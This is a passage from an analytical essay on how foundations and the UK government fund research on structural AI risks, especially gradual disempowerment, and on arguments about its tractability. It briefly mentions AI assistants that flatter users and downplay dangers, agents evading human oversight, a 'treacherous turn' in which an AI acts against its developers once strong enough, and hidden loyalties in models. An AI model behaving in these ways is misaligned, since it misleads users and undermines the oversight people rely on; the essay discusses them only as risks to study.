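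The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records are more detailed. In 2024 it added two special tracks to its grant round, each with its own recommenders. According to the fund's *Application Announcement* (2024), the Freedom Track responded to the danger that AI would concentrate authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, while the Fairness Track covered monopolies, discrimination and access to AI. The announcement predates *Gradual Disempowerment* by at least six months, so the paper cannot have prompted it.

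The Freedom Track recommended $3.29m and the Fairness Track $2.26m, together about 29% of the $19.01m recommended in the round. But these tracks again cover a mixture of work. The two largest Freedom recommendations were $353,000 for Global Shield, which lobbies governments about global catastrophes of all kinds, and $352,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Fairness Track's second-largest recommendation was $365,000 for the work of Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies inequality and health care. The Freedom Track supplied only $12,000 of the $64,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, and the rest was based on an average of all the recommenders' judgements.

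The Future of Life Institute's call for projects on power concentration is the clearest exception to the pattern of neglect. The institute offered up to $4m, with review rounds starting in July and October 2024. It mainly feared that a few people or companies would gain control, but it also warned of "rampant decision automation subverting meaningful individual agency", which is close to gradual disempowerment. It suggested topics including human agency in a world where labour has lost its value. Among the 13 projects, Formation Research will try to forecast how power structures could become locked in for long periods, and another team will build an index of how AI helps to concentrate power under different types of government. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. The institute has not published the amount of each grant,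 though it expected most requests to be between $100,000 and $500,000.

In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute made 16 grants, totaling $240,000 and averaging $15,000, for research on how AI could help with problems such as poverty and disease (Future of Life Institute, 2024). These grants concern AI's effects on society, but few people would count them as work on a structural risk.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, is a more doubtful exception. For example, it granted Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 for 2024–2025 to study how AI systems can adapt quickly and safely to new teams. This work looks beyond the behaviour of a single system, as structural research must, but it does not address whether people keep their influence over companies and governments.

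The choice of rule has a very large effect on the total for 2024:

| What counts as structural work | Grants included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the group that led *Gradual Disempowerment* | One Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendation | $64,000 |
| Money under a label about freedom or fairness | The fund's two special tracks | $5.55m |
| The same, plus money under a label about power | The two tracks and the Future of Life Institute's call | Up to $9.55m |

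The largest total is about 150 times the smallest, a wider range than the hundredfold one Kwa expects for the tractability of most problems. Two funders who agreed about tractability could therefore disagree about whether to fund structural work because they had counted its existing funding differently. Neither end of the range is a good estimate. The lowest figure leaves out the group's other income and everyone else in the field, and the highest includes a good deal of work on other problems, some of it spread over up to three years. Even so, the highest figure is well under half of what Open Philanthropy spent on agent benchmarks in 2024, so it is hard to find a counting rule that makes structural work look well funded by comparison.

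Much less information is available for the first months of 2025. Open Philanthropy was still collecting applications for its $40m call, and in July the Cooperative AI Foundation had not yet published four of that year's grants.

### Unpublished grants and missing applicants

Public databases omit some grants. Berger warned that Open Philanthropy's database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work, because it generally left out grants that the foundation advised on for donors other than Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's philanthropic body. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. If they had unusual funding preferences, the database would misrepresent what the foundation's staff were willing to recommend.

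A bigger gap is that the database omits rejected applications. Suppose a foundation makes 100 AI grants in a year and none concerns structural risk. It may have rejected 30 good proposals on structural risk because its staff thought the problem intractable, rejected 30 poor ones though it would have liked to fund better ones, or received none at all. The database would look the same in all three cases, but only the first would support the claim that doubts about tractability kept money away.

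Telling them apart would require knowing how many applications each subject received and why funders refused the unsuccessful ones. Coefficient Giving did not plan to give feedback on most of the short expressions of interest submitted to its governance call, so many unsuccessful applicants will not know why they were refused. Open Philanthropy described its technical call as partly an experiment to learn about the demand for funding, which suggests that the largest funder in the field was unsure how many people wanted money.

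The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) is a rare record of unmet demand for funding. It lists recommendations beyond the level that Jaan Tallinn funded, in the hope that other donors will fund them. But it covers only applicants whom the recommenders wanted to support. A researcher who read a call, decided that it excluded her idea and never applied would not appear on that list or in any grants database.

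## What government research programmes have funded as systemic safety

Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call referred researchers to the British government's Systemic AI Safety Grants, but the first phase had already stopped taking applications by mid-December 2024. The grants are still a good test of what happens when a funder asks for research on AI's effects on society, because the government published both its invitation to apply and the projects it chose.

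### The invitation

Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, with up to £8.5m in grants. The government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* describes the aim as learning how "our institutions, systems and infrastructure can adapt" to AI. The grants were meant to broaden the remit of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which had mostly tested models until then.

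The institute contrasted systemic safety with model safety. In its guide for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the example for misinformation is that projects could help people to trust legitimate content in a world of unreliable AI output, but not train a model to be more accurate.

Systemic safety in this sense is defined by where the remedy is applied, so it can include work on risks that are not structural in origin. For example, protecting a power grid against hackers who use AI is systemic safety because it changes the grid rather than the model, but the risk is ordinary misuse. A programme on systemic safety could therefore spend all its money without addressing any structural risk.

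The guide did allow for structural work, however. It lists ten sectors, from education to emergency services, and five cross-sector topics, including monitoring how people deploy AI throughout society. Under the labour market, it includes the question of how to encourage AI that complements workers instead of replacing them, so that workers become more valuable. A successful answer would preserve some of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues regard as a safeguard.

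The guide's one worked example, a project to classify and monitor how much people rely on AI, using legal and medical advice as the case, comes closer still. According to the guide, public bodies lack figures on how much people use AI for such advice, standard measures of how much reliance is appropriate, and scenarios for how heavy use would affect the two professions. A survey of how often officials overrule AI advice would have been a natural extension. So in 2024 a government funder could already describe in some detail a project it was willing to fund on a diffuse risk.

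The guide is less helpful on why reliance might be dangerous. It describes overreliance as acting on incorrect outputs or being unprepared when an AI system suddenly becomes unavailable, but the freight company's directors had neither problem.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, also capped budgets at £200,000 and asked for work on challenges expected within two to five years. Proposals had to be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". An earlier notice, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, had said priority would go to "concrete, actionable approaches". These conditions test readiness more than tractability, and a purely theoretical study of how states stop needing their citizens would probably have failed them.

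But the institute set undemanding criteria for success, which did not require anyone to show that a risk had fallen. The first phase would succeed mainly by identifying promising directions for larger second-phase grants and by giving researchers a shared understanding of the field.

### The 20 awards

The institute received over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and the institute chose 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Fewer than 7% of applicants got a grant. Sorting the winners by their titles and the institute's brief descriptions gives these counts:

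| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A particular sector or hazard | 11 | Language models in clinics; synthetic data for self-driving cars; disinformation during security incidents |
| AI behaviour or incidents in general | 4 | AI agents in competitive games; investigating AI safety incidents |
| People's role in particular kinds of work or decision | 4 | AI risk training for union members; AI in the courts |
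| A general loss of human influence | 0 | None |
| Unclear from the title | 1 | A project on resilience and accountability in "AI navigation" |

Someone with the full proposals might move a few projects between rows, but the zero seems unlikely to become a large number.

The four projects on people's role come nearest to addressing structural risks. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads one on how workplaces can counter systemic risks. A team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities is studying AI in the public sector, and another, led from King's College London, is studying the skills people need to work with AI-controlled machinery. The fourth, at Ulster University, concerns AI agents in judicial decision-making, which matters a good deal for disempowerment because courts are one of the places where citizens can still hold a government to account. If all four received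 the maximum grant, they cost £800,000 in total, a fifth of the £4m first-phase budget reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

Each of the four deals with one kind of workplace or institution. Judging by their titles, none is about whether losing influence in one institution makes it harder to keep influence in the others. That is one of the most important and most easily doubted steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

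Some of the projects on AI behaviour concern structural risks other than people losing control of their institutions. One aim of the work on agents in games is to find out how competition or collusion might emerge without any designer intending it. Such unintended outcomes fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's category of structural risk.

The zero does not show how the institute judged disempowerment research. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, after applications had closed, so no applicant could have built a proposal on it. The institute has not published the subjects of the 280 or so unsuccessful applications, and it had warned that it might choose the shortlist partly at random. The numbers do show that a call about AI and society can attract far more researchers than it can fund.

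### The new name and what followed it

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the institute. Kyle (2025), Donelan's successor as technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse.

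The 20 grants went ahead under the new name, but no second phase seems to have followed. The first phase used £4m of the £8.5m earmarked, and the institute had said the results would help decide who received the larger grants. The projects were due to run for about 12 months, so those results should have been available in 2026.

The institute continued to support some work on the subject. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. A study of reliance on AI could plausibly have fit the fourth. The institute also has its own Societal Resilience Team, and a partnership with Microsoft that it announced in May 2026 includes research in that area.

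The AI Security Institute has a research area named "Human Influence", which studies how AI systems could sway people's views and reduce their individual autonomy. In April 2026 the team published work on models that flatter their users. The name could be misread as referring to the influence that humans would lose through gradual disempowerment. Manipulation could contribute to that loss but is not necessary for it.

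The institute's larger grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds alignment research rather than systemic safety. It began in July 2025 with over £15m and grew to more than £27m in February 2026, nearly seven times the first phase of the systemic grants. The money is spread over some 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1m. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which is more than the entire first phase of the systemic grants. The nearly sevenfold difference slightly exaggerates the government's own preference for alignment research, because other companies, some philanthropists and public bodies in Canada and Australia also contributed.

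The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* accepts projects on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or on how to design systems that do not attempt them. A proposal on gradual disempowerment would not have qualified, because it concerns systems like the freight company's, which is obedient and would count as a complete success by both criteria.

### The October 2026 package

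In October 2026, before the Budget, the Treasury announced a much bigger set of AI investments. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totals the listed items at £621m. Two-thirds of that goes to four security programmes: £165m for defence against biological threats, £130m for two cyber-defence schemes and an extra £120m for the AI Security Institute.

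The item closest to a structural risk is £23m over three years for the AI Economics Institute. In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the employment minister Andrew Western said the institute was meant to understand AI's effects on productivity, growth, employment and living standards, including how they differ between regions, generations and social groups. He was answering a question about how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs.

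The £23m is under 4% of the package, but nearly six times the first phase of the systemic grants. These figures suggest that Britain has started to take diffuse risks more seriously but still partly neglects them. Neither sum is specifically for studying gradual disempowerment.

A new economics institute could track one of the early stages of disempowerment, the decline of wages as a source of people's bargaining power. Living standards are a less reliable guide, because incomes can rise while people lose power, and a programme that measured only incomes would record this as an improvement. The institute would need to study who makes decisions as well as who gets paid.

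### Two contrasts

AI Forge is a joint programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US National Science Foundation. Manifund lists the programme's subjects as interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, and puts its latest awards at about $1.5m each over one year. Each award is worth more than five of the largest British systemic grants combined.

All four subjects are properties of an AI system or of the means of checking it. A researcher might get funding to test whether an AI adviser explains itself clearly enough for a board to disagree with it. A study of what the board would lose by disagreeing would probably not qualify under that description, because it concerns markets.

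A call on multi-agent safety, which closed in August 2026, invited research on risks that arise between AI systems. Its funders included the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British public body), Google DeepMind and several philanthropic organisations. They offered up to $10m in total, in awards of up to $1m over one or two years. A proposal to study whether rival companies' AI agents push one another to remove human checks might have had a chance, but a survey of civil servants would have been a poor fit.

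### Why officials prefer concrete hazards

British ministers have justified these choices by appealing to security and economic growth. They have not argued that diffuse risks are intractable, so the preference for concrete hazards may have little to do with tractability.

The security argument is the most persuasive official reason, at least for the institute itself. Few other bodies have both early access to the strongest models and knowledge of how terrorists and hostile states operate, and it would be odd to use that access to study pay and promotion. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted Britain to be "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack" using AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also includes preparation for incidents in which AI agents evade human oversight. Gradual disempowerment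 may involve neither an attacker nor evasion, so a security body has no obvious reason to lead work on it. That would justify giving the work to another part of government, but not leaving it undone.

Officials must also account for what they spend. The Challenge Fund required applicants to show "clear pathways to impact" and grant recipients to report against financial and non-financial measures of performance. The AI Security Institute would normally pay only after approving a final evaluation report, though it would consider payments at milestones. These rules apply to both technical and social research, but a project that produces a working tool can meet them much more easily than one that studies how boards make decisions. Late payment also favours universities over new nonprofits, which often cannot wait for their money.

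Countable results are attractive, and cyber defence can provide them. Two government pilots using advanced AI have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, a figure that a minister can give to Parliament. The figure does not measure how many of these an attacker would have found, or how much damage would have followed. Still, officials were willing to fund the first phase of the systemic grants on the promise of ideas and a research community, so accountability for public money evidently does not require a count of harms prevented.

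Time limits are a weaker reason. A horizon of two to five years rules out research on a fully automated economy, but not on the first steps towards one, such as officials getting used to accepting a machine's recommendations. The government can also commit for longer than a year, as it has with the AI Economics Institute.

### Whether public money suits slow problems

There is a good case for governments to fund research on slow, diffuse risks even if foundations do not. The whole population would benefit, so no company has much reason to pay for it. Governments also hold information that outsiders struggle to get. A department could record how often its staff reject an AI system's advice every year, using the same method, whereas a university team might spend most of a £200,000 grant negotiating for access. Government budgets also do not depend on one or two wealthy families.

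The British record gives little reason to expect patience from public funders. The prime minister called a general election on the day Donelan announced the systemic safety grants, and their party lost it six weeks later. Within nine months of the announcement, the institute had a new name and a narrower public mission. States last longer than foundations, but their programmes may not, and a foundation whose donors stay interested for a decade can offer a small field more stability than a ministry can.

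Governments also have a stake in what this research finds. According to the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the institute argued when it opened the systemic grants that tackling the risks would raise public confidence in AI and help the country use it for growth. In its October 2026 package, the Treasury likewise promises faster public services and wider adoption of AI. A department that had just cut staff because of its AI systems would not welcome research showing that its officials had stopped questioning them.

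Outside grants partly address this conflict of interest. Under the systemic programme, researchers own the intellectual property they produce and must make every reasonable effort to share their results with the public. These terms would make it hard for a department to suppress a finding, although it could still decline to fund the next study.

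## The argument that there is nothing useful to fund yet

Ministers and foundations have seldom said in public that structural risks are intractable. The people who come closest are researchers, mostly in online discussions of *Gradual Disempowerment*. No single critic has made the whole case, but their points fit together into an argument that a funder could act on:

1. Nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.
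2. Competition causes the drift, so even people who see it coming will find it hard to steer away.
3. Where steering is possible, people will notice the problem in time, and AI systems aligned with their interests will advise them.
4. Few people or projects could use money well now.
5. Money therefore does more good elsewhere.

One can accept several of the argument's premises and still reject its conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plan, and one of them doubts the field is ready for much money, yet they want more people to work on it.

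### The missing plan

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, shares the worry about gradual disempowerment but is more pessimistic about the remedies. He writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good proposed solution and that all the known options are "horrible, perhaps unthinkably so".

The 80,000 Hours profile of the problem lists several proposals from the 2025 paper, including rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people while remaining competitive. None of them would obviously save the freight company's depot. Under an oversight rule, the directors would have to approve the closure, and they would, because refusing still costs them 6 pence in the pound. A tax could compensate the town, provided other governments did not lure the company away with a lower one. Measures with such weaknesses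 do not amount to a plan, so the first premise is true.

There is not even an agreed description of success. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and colleagues, thinks the most helpful first step would be to identify a future that is coherent, feasible and good, and in May 2025 he was spending most of his time trying to do that. He wanted to know, for example, whether society could keep running at human speed for a while after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. The lack of an agreed description is a problem for a funder like Coefficient Giving, which does not fund projects when it is unsure what success would look like.

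The better-funded parts of AI safety have a similar gap. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's co-authors, spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would involve. He says he never heard of a plan that went much beyond solving alignment while avoiding an arms race. The closest he found was a checklist by the researcher Sam Bowman, which contained almost nothing about power or the state.

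Foundations fund alignment research even though the field has no complete plan. This is reasonable because researchers can test an idea on a model within a week and learn from its failure. The case for funding work on gradual disempowerment depends on whether anyone can name a first step that would be equally informative.

### An exchange about steering history

Forethought is a small research group that studies how society could handle a rapid transition to superintelligent AI. When it announced its launch in early 2025, a reader asked whether plans for avoiding gradual disempowerment would be within its scope. A team member replied that they would, but that colleagues disagreed about how valuable the work was. The team member expected people to foresee the bad scenarios and act, and thought some of the likelier scenarios might be "alien" rather than bad. It also seemed "particularly hard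 to steer the course of history away from" those that were bad.

David Krueger, also a co-author of the paper, disagreed. He thought many people were failing to see the problem coming, including the AI safety community, which had been too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competitiveness. Even if people did see it coming, he argued, that would not be enough, because the scenarios are social dilemmas, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. He understood the team member to mean that the problem would not stay neglected and was not tractable. He thought it was neglected now, "could require a lot of work to become tractable", and was important enough to deserve that work.

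Expecting people to act in time is compatible with doubting that anyone can steer the outcome, because the two views can apply to different futures. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people would deal with gradual disempowerment unaided, a 30% chance that nothing could stop it, and a 10% chance that the outcome depends on work done beforehand. Only that 10% chance gives a funder a reason to pay for the work. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of Forethought, has said much the same about AI takeover, arguing that futures in which it is very likely or very unlikely whatever anyone does are not the interesting ones for someone deciding how to act.

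The case against funding succeeds only if futures whose outcome depends on preparation are very improbable. Neither side of the exchange offered evidence on how probable they are. Even a 1% chance would matter a great deal with humanity's whole future at stake, although such reasoning can justify spending on almost any remote possibility.

The team member did see one practical consequence, but was very unsure about it. The more seriously someone takes these scenarios, the more reason they have to prefer that AGI be developed by a single project, perhaps a multilateral one, rather than by many competing companies and countries. Governments could in principle choose such a project, so foresight has some use despite competition.

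Douglas guesses that moving development into one nationalised laboratory would reduce racing and the risk of misalignment, but would make a coup more likely and weaken citizens' position against the state. He also thinks readers of the paper have put too much emphasis on competition. Some technologies, such as certain drugs, make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, so even a world government that ended all rivalry might solve only part of the problem.

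### Whether aligned advisers would be enough

The third premise has had the most thorough discussion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised what Duvenaud called an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Greenblatt argued that if engineers learn to make an AI system reliably serve a particular person or organisation, people could ask their systems where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead. If the answer was that all humans would lose power, they would choose something else.

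Shareholders, directors and officials each want to keep their own power, and Greenblatt thinks this is enough to keep at least some humans in control, even without cooperation. He does not mind if AI systems make all the decisions, because what matters to him is who gets to spend the profits. If a few organisations went astray, he thinks everyone else could restrain them through the courts.

Defenders of the paper replied that leaders have less freedom than this assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers already serve the institutions they nominally direct, and get a share of the power and money in return. Developers also do not seriously try to align today's systems with individual users. An assistant built to obey the law might confirm that its user was losing power, explain that only radical reform of government would help, and refuse to assist with anything that might destabilise the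 state.

One reply included a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete for a week, and only the team that is more powerful at the end survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Team A wins, and its humans are no longer in control. Greenblatt thought a model like this was reasonable but asked why only one team could survive.

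The question is a good one because the answer depends on how much it costs to keep humans in charge. The freight company could afford to overrule its AI at first, but not ten years later. Duvenaud similarly says that people may be fine if coordination requires little sacrifice, but might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it requires a lot.

Duvenaud thinks the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might commit their states in advance to threats so elaborate that no settlement is possible. He says he is not certain which is more likely.

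Tom Davidson, another co-founder of Forethought, is more hopeful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written in a couple of days, he points out that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and honest AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. Even when human labour is worthless, some people will still own capital, and governments could tax AI systems' income at more than 50%. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

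Davidson then makes the best case he can for the other side. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting the systems for particular customers. Most customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Truthful assistants are on sale, but people who use the flattering ones deny that the others are any more truthful and take the warnings as an attack on their own status. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected. It directly challenges the third premise, because good advice exists in it and most people do not take it.

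Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, objects more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that each proposed solution moves the burden to another institution. For example, someone worried about wages might trust the state to redistribute income, and someone worried about the state might trust voters to control it. A comment on the essay compares this to the bystander effect, because specialists in one part of society assume that the answer lies in another part, which they understand less well.

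Parts of Davidson's argument fit this description. He expects people to keep their influence over culture if they stay rich, and he relies partly on taxation to keep them rich, which requires a state that still serves them. But relying on another institution is not always a mistake, since courts do restrain companies and voters do replace governments. Kulveit's objection is decisive only if the institutions weaken together, which is the part of his theory with the least evidence.

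Another contributor to the discussion gave an even stronger reason to leave the problem alone. If an aligned AGI cannot solve it, people cannot either, so they should work on something more tractable. The contributor also countered that, because companies train AI systems in skills that sell, a system that is superhuman at most tasks could still be poor at understanding how institutions drift. Human research would then still be useful, especially if it started early.

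Greenblatt and Davidson also claim only that some humans would keep power. Davidson accepts that most people might lose theirs. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this could happen in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In her scenario, citizens keep the vote, but political parties use biased AI systems to choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group decides on investment and foreign policy. Such voters might never think to ask an AI adviser whether they were losing influence.

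### Who could use the money

In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, Duvenaud compared gradual disempowerment with a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its developers. He thought that work on treacherous turns was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". Duvenaud wants the field to grow, and his comparison does not imply that nobody in it could use money.

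Forethought could have used more money when it launched. It had funding from two wealthy donors until about March 2026 and was looking for another $1m to $2m, partly to hire more researchers. Gradual disempowerment was only one of many subjects in its scope. But Forethought planned to stay small and to recruit from the handful of people with the best records in this kind of research, and there probably would not have been enough of them for it to use a $20m grant.

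Douglas's list of research projects, published in May 2025, is a better test of whether there is anything to fund. The projects range from history to mathematics, and several are about measuring human influence. He thought a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He gave no budgets, so the costs of the three projects below are rough estimates based on ordinary salaries.

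Douglas wanted someone to explain why Norway did not become a rentier state. A historian could spend six months on this, for perhaps $50,000, and work out which institutions kept the government answerable once it had oil money, and how. If the courts, the press and the civil service mattered most, a funder would have some idea of what to strengthen. If the explanation is that Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, the case offers little reassurance, because AI could end both. Economists had written a good deal about Norway's oil long before 2025, but no study seems to have applied this work to Douglas's question.

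Researchers can now run simulations in which hundreds of AI agents interact. Douglas wanted to know how ideas spread among the agents, and how well they can escape a stable situation that is bad for all of them. A year of an engineer's time plus computing might cost $300,000, which would pay for a set of experiments and software that others could reuse.

Researchers could use the experiments to test Duvenaud's crux quite directly, by giving the same social dilemma to groups of weaker and stronger models and seeing which groups cooperate more. If the stronger models cooperated much more, that would support the third premise and weaken the case for further spending. The evidence would be imperfect, since simulated agents do not have voters or shareholders to satisfy. The British systemic safety grants and the 2026 call on multi-agent safety have both offered money for related work, although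 neither was specifically about human influence.

**A benchmark for human–AI teams.** AI developers compete for high scores on standard tests, most of which measure an AI system working alone. Douglas suggested testing how well a person and an AI system work together, hoping this would lead developers to put more effort into systems that complement people. He noted that tests with human users are expensive. Paying 300 participants $50 an hour for four hours would cost $60,000, and two researchers for a year might cost another $250,000.

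It is less clear what such a benchmark would change. A critic in the discussion of the list argued that full automation would follow soon anyway, and that making AI more useful to workers would attract more investment to AI in general. The reply was that the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable, so extending it even modestly would help. The critic's objection seems stronger, because companies save far more by replacing an employee than by helping one. Such benchmarks have not displaced the ones that developers advertise.

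The three projects would cost about $660,000 in total, within the range Coefficient Giving preferred for a single grant. So there were things to fund in 2025, but the list lacked both people who had agreed to do the work and an organisation to employ them. Many of the projects were also far too small individually for a large foundation. Twenty hours of a student's time at $25 an hour costs $500, and assessing an application for it could easily cost more.

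Training programmes can bundle small projects like these. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), published in July 2025, two months after the list came out, summarised a project for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit mentored the project. Douglas had also offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans that readers sent him, and according to a later note on his post, seven arrived. That is a respectable response to a blog post, but it suggests that the field could absorb hundreds of thousands of dollars more easily than tens of millions. Others have since proposed more projects, including MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, which Forethought published in March 2026.

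Some people in the field do not want it to grow quickly. In a discussion of whether effective altruists should move into these areas, one researcher would not have doubled the number of people working on them if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism (judging actions only by their results). The researcher feared that these newcomers would think about individuals and miss how power shifts to institutions. The reply was that almost nobody was doing the work, and that a narrow group had also started the field of AI alignment. For a funder, the worry is mainly a reason to look for historians and political scientists as well as the usual applicants.

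### When nobody has tried

80,000 Hours says AI-enabled power concentration is so neglected that it is hard to tell how tractable it is. It knows of only a few dozen people working on the risk, not all of them full-time, and says nobody knows what works because so few have tried anything. The same could be true of gradual disempowerment. Funders hold back because nobody has shown what works, and the lack of funding keeps anyone from finding out.

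Advocates can use this circle to defend almost any project. Someone proposing a perpetual motion machine could also say that sceptics have never funded a proper attempt. Not knowing whether a problem is tractable supports funding only if there is a separate reason to think it might be soluble.

80,000 Hours gives two reasons to think power concentration is tractable. Nearly everyone would lose from it, including most of today's powerful people, and a few countermeasures already look feasible. The first reason also applies to gradual disempowerment, since a world in which all humans lose power is bad for the rich too. But if Krueger is right about social dilemmas, people may fail to act together even when they share an interest in doing so. The second reason applies less well, because many of the countermeasures are designed to catch deliberate wrongdoing.

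A weakness of Krueger's position is that if a problem "could require a lot of work to become tractable", no amount of failure need count against it, because the work needed might always exceed the work done so far. In Cotton-Barratt's model, too, failure is only weak evidence that a problem is insoluble. Ignorance can justify the first few grants in a field, but later grants need to rest on what the first few found. A funder can avoid an open-ended commitment by judging individual projects and deciding beforehand which results would end the funding. This approach suits the agent simulations but not the search for a good future, because it is hard to say what would count as failing to find one.

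The estimates of intractability are just as poorly supported. The Forethought team member was writing a brief comment, Davidson's notes are marked as very rough, and neither claimed to offer more than that. A foundation that cited opinions like these as its reason for not funding a field would be relying on a few days' thought.

Trying out interventions can also do damage. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans against power concentration could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. Hadshar gives the example of auditing AI models for secret loyalties. Audits could prevent a company from staging a coup, but could also remove a safeguard that a well-meaning company built in to stop a government from misusing the model. The Norway study could hardly do comparable harm, so the circle is easier to break with research than with interventions.

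### Whether the money does more good elsewhere

MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into work on extreme power concentration. He considers the ratio "out of whack". He also asked participants at the Existential Security Summit where they would send a highly capable person. Power concentration came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second, and the governance of a world with AGI tied for third, ahead of biological risks.

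Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably unrepresentative. They were also asked to imagine someone who could work productively on any of the areas. That sets aside the doubt about tractability, so the ranking shows which problems the respondents thought important and neglected, but provides very little evidence about whether money would help.

MacAskill's ratios and Davidson's guess together give a rough idea of how intractable gradual disempowerment would have to be for the conclusion to hold. Suppose it is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI, would be equally bad, and receives a hundredth of the funding. With logarithmic returns, a dollar spent on it does more good unless the problem is also more than ten times less tractable. If it receives a tenth of the funding, a dollar does as much good only if the two problems are equally tractable.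 MacAskill's ratios are for power concentration, and gradual disempowerment may receive even less. A funder could therefore accept Davidson's scepticism in full and still have reason to make some grants, though the calculation does not settle the matter.

A funder could also keep the money and spend it on the same problem later, and Davidson recommends something like this. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, but gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happened, with much better AI to help them. This is probably the strongest argument for the fifth premise, and a good reason to postpone an expensive programme whose design depends on what future institutions look like.

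Waiting is riskier if people become less able to respond as they lose influence, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work may not listen to them by the time they see the problem. People who wait also need to know which signs should prompt them to act, and a few hundred thousand dollars of research now would be a cheap way to find out.

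## Other explanations for the lack of funding

Brief comments and rough notes would be weak grounds for leaving a whole field unfunded, so funders may have had other reasons. Seven are plausible enough to test alongside low tractability.

| Possible main reason | What one would then expect to see |
|---|---|
| Low tractability | Funders also avoid other problems that nobody knows how to solve |
| Doubt that the risk is serious or well defined | Funders turn down even well-designed projects on it, while backing neighbouring risks |
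| Belief that others will handle it | Funders send applicants elsewhere, or expect governments or later AI systems to do the work |
| Too few grantmakers | Small, unfamiliar projects lose out in every field, and money sits unspent |
| Too few applicants | Calls on the subject attract few good proposals, and extra money changes little |
| A shared outlook among funders | Funders from other backgrounds choose differently |
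| Political exposure | Funders avoid advocacy but still pay for research |
| Dependence on one donor | A whole field gains or loses money when that donor's view changes |

### An unsolved problem that funders did back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked since 2005 on the danger that a superintelligent AI might harm humanity. Its researchers thought that aligning such a system with human values was extremely difficult. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history by Campos and Schiff, reports that Open Philanthropy helped to sustain MIRI anyway.

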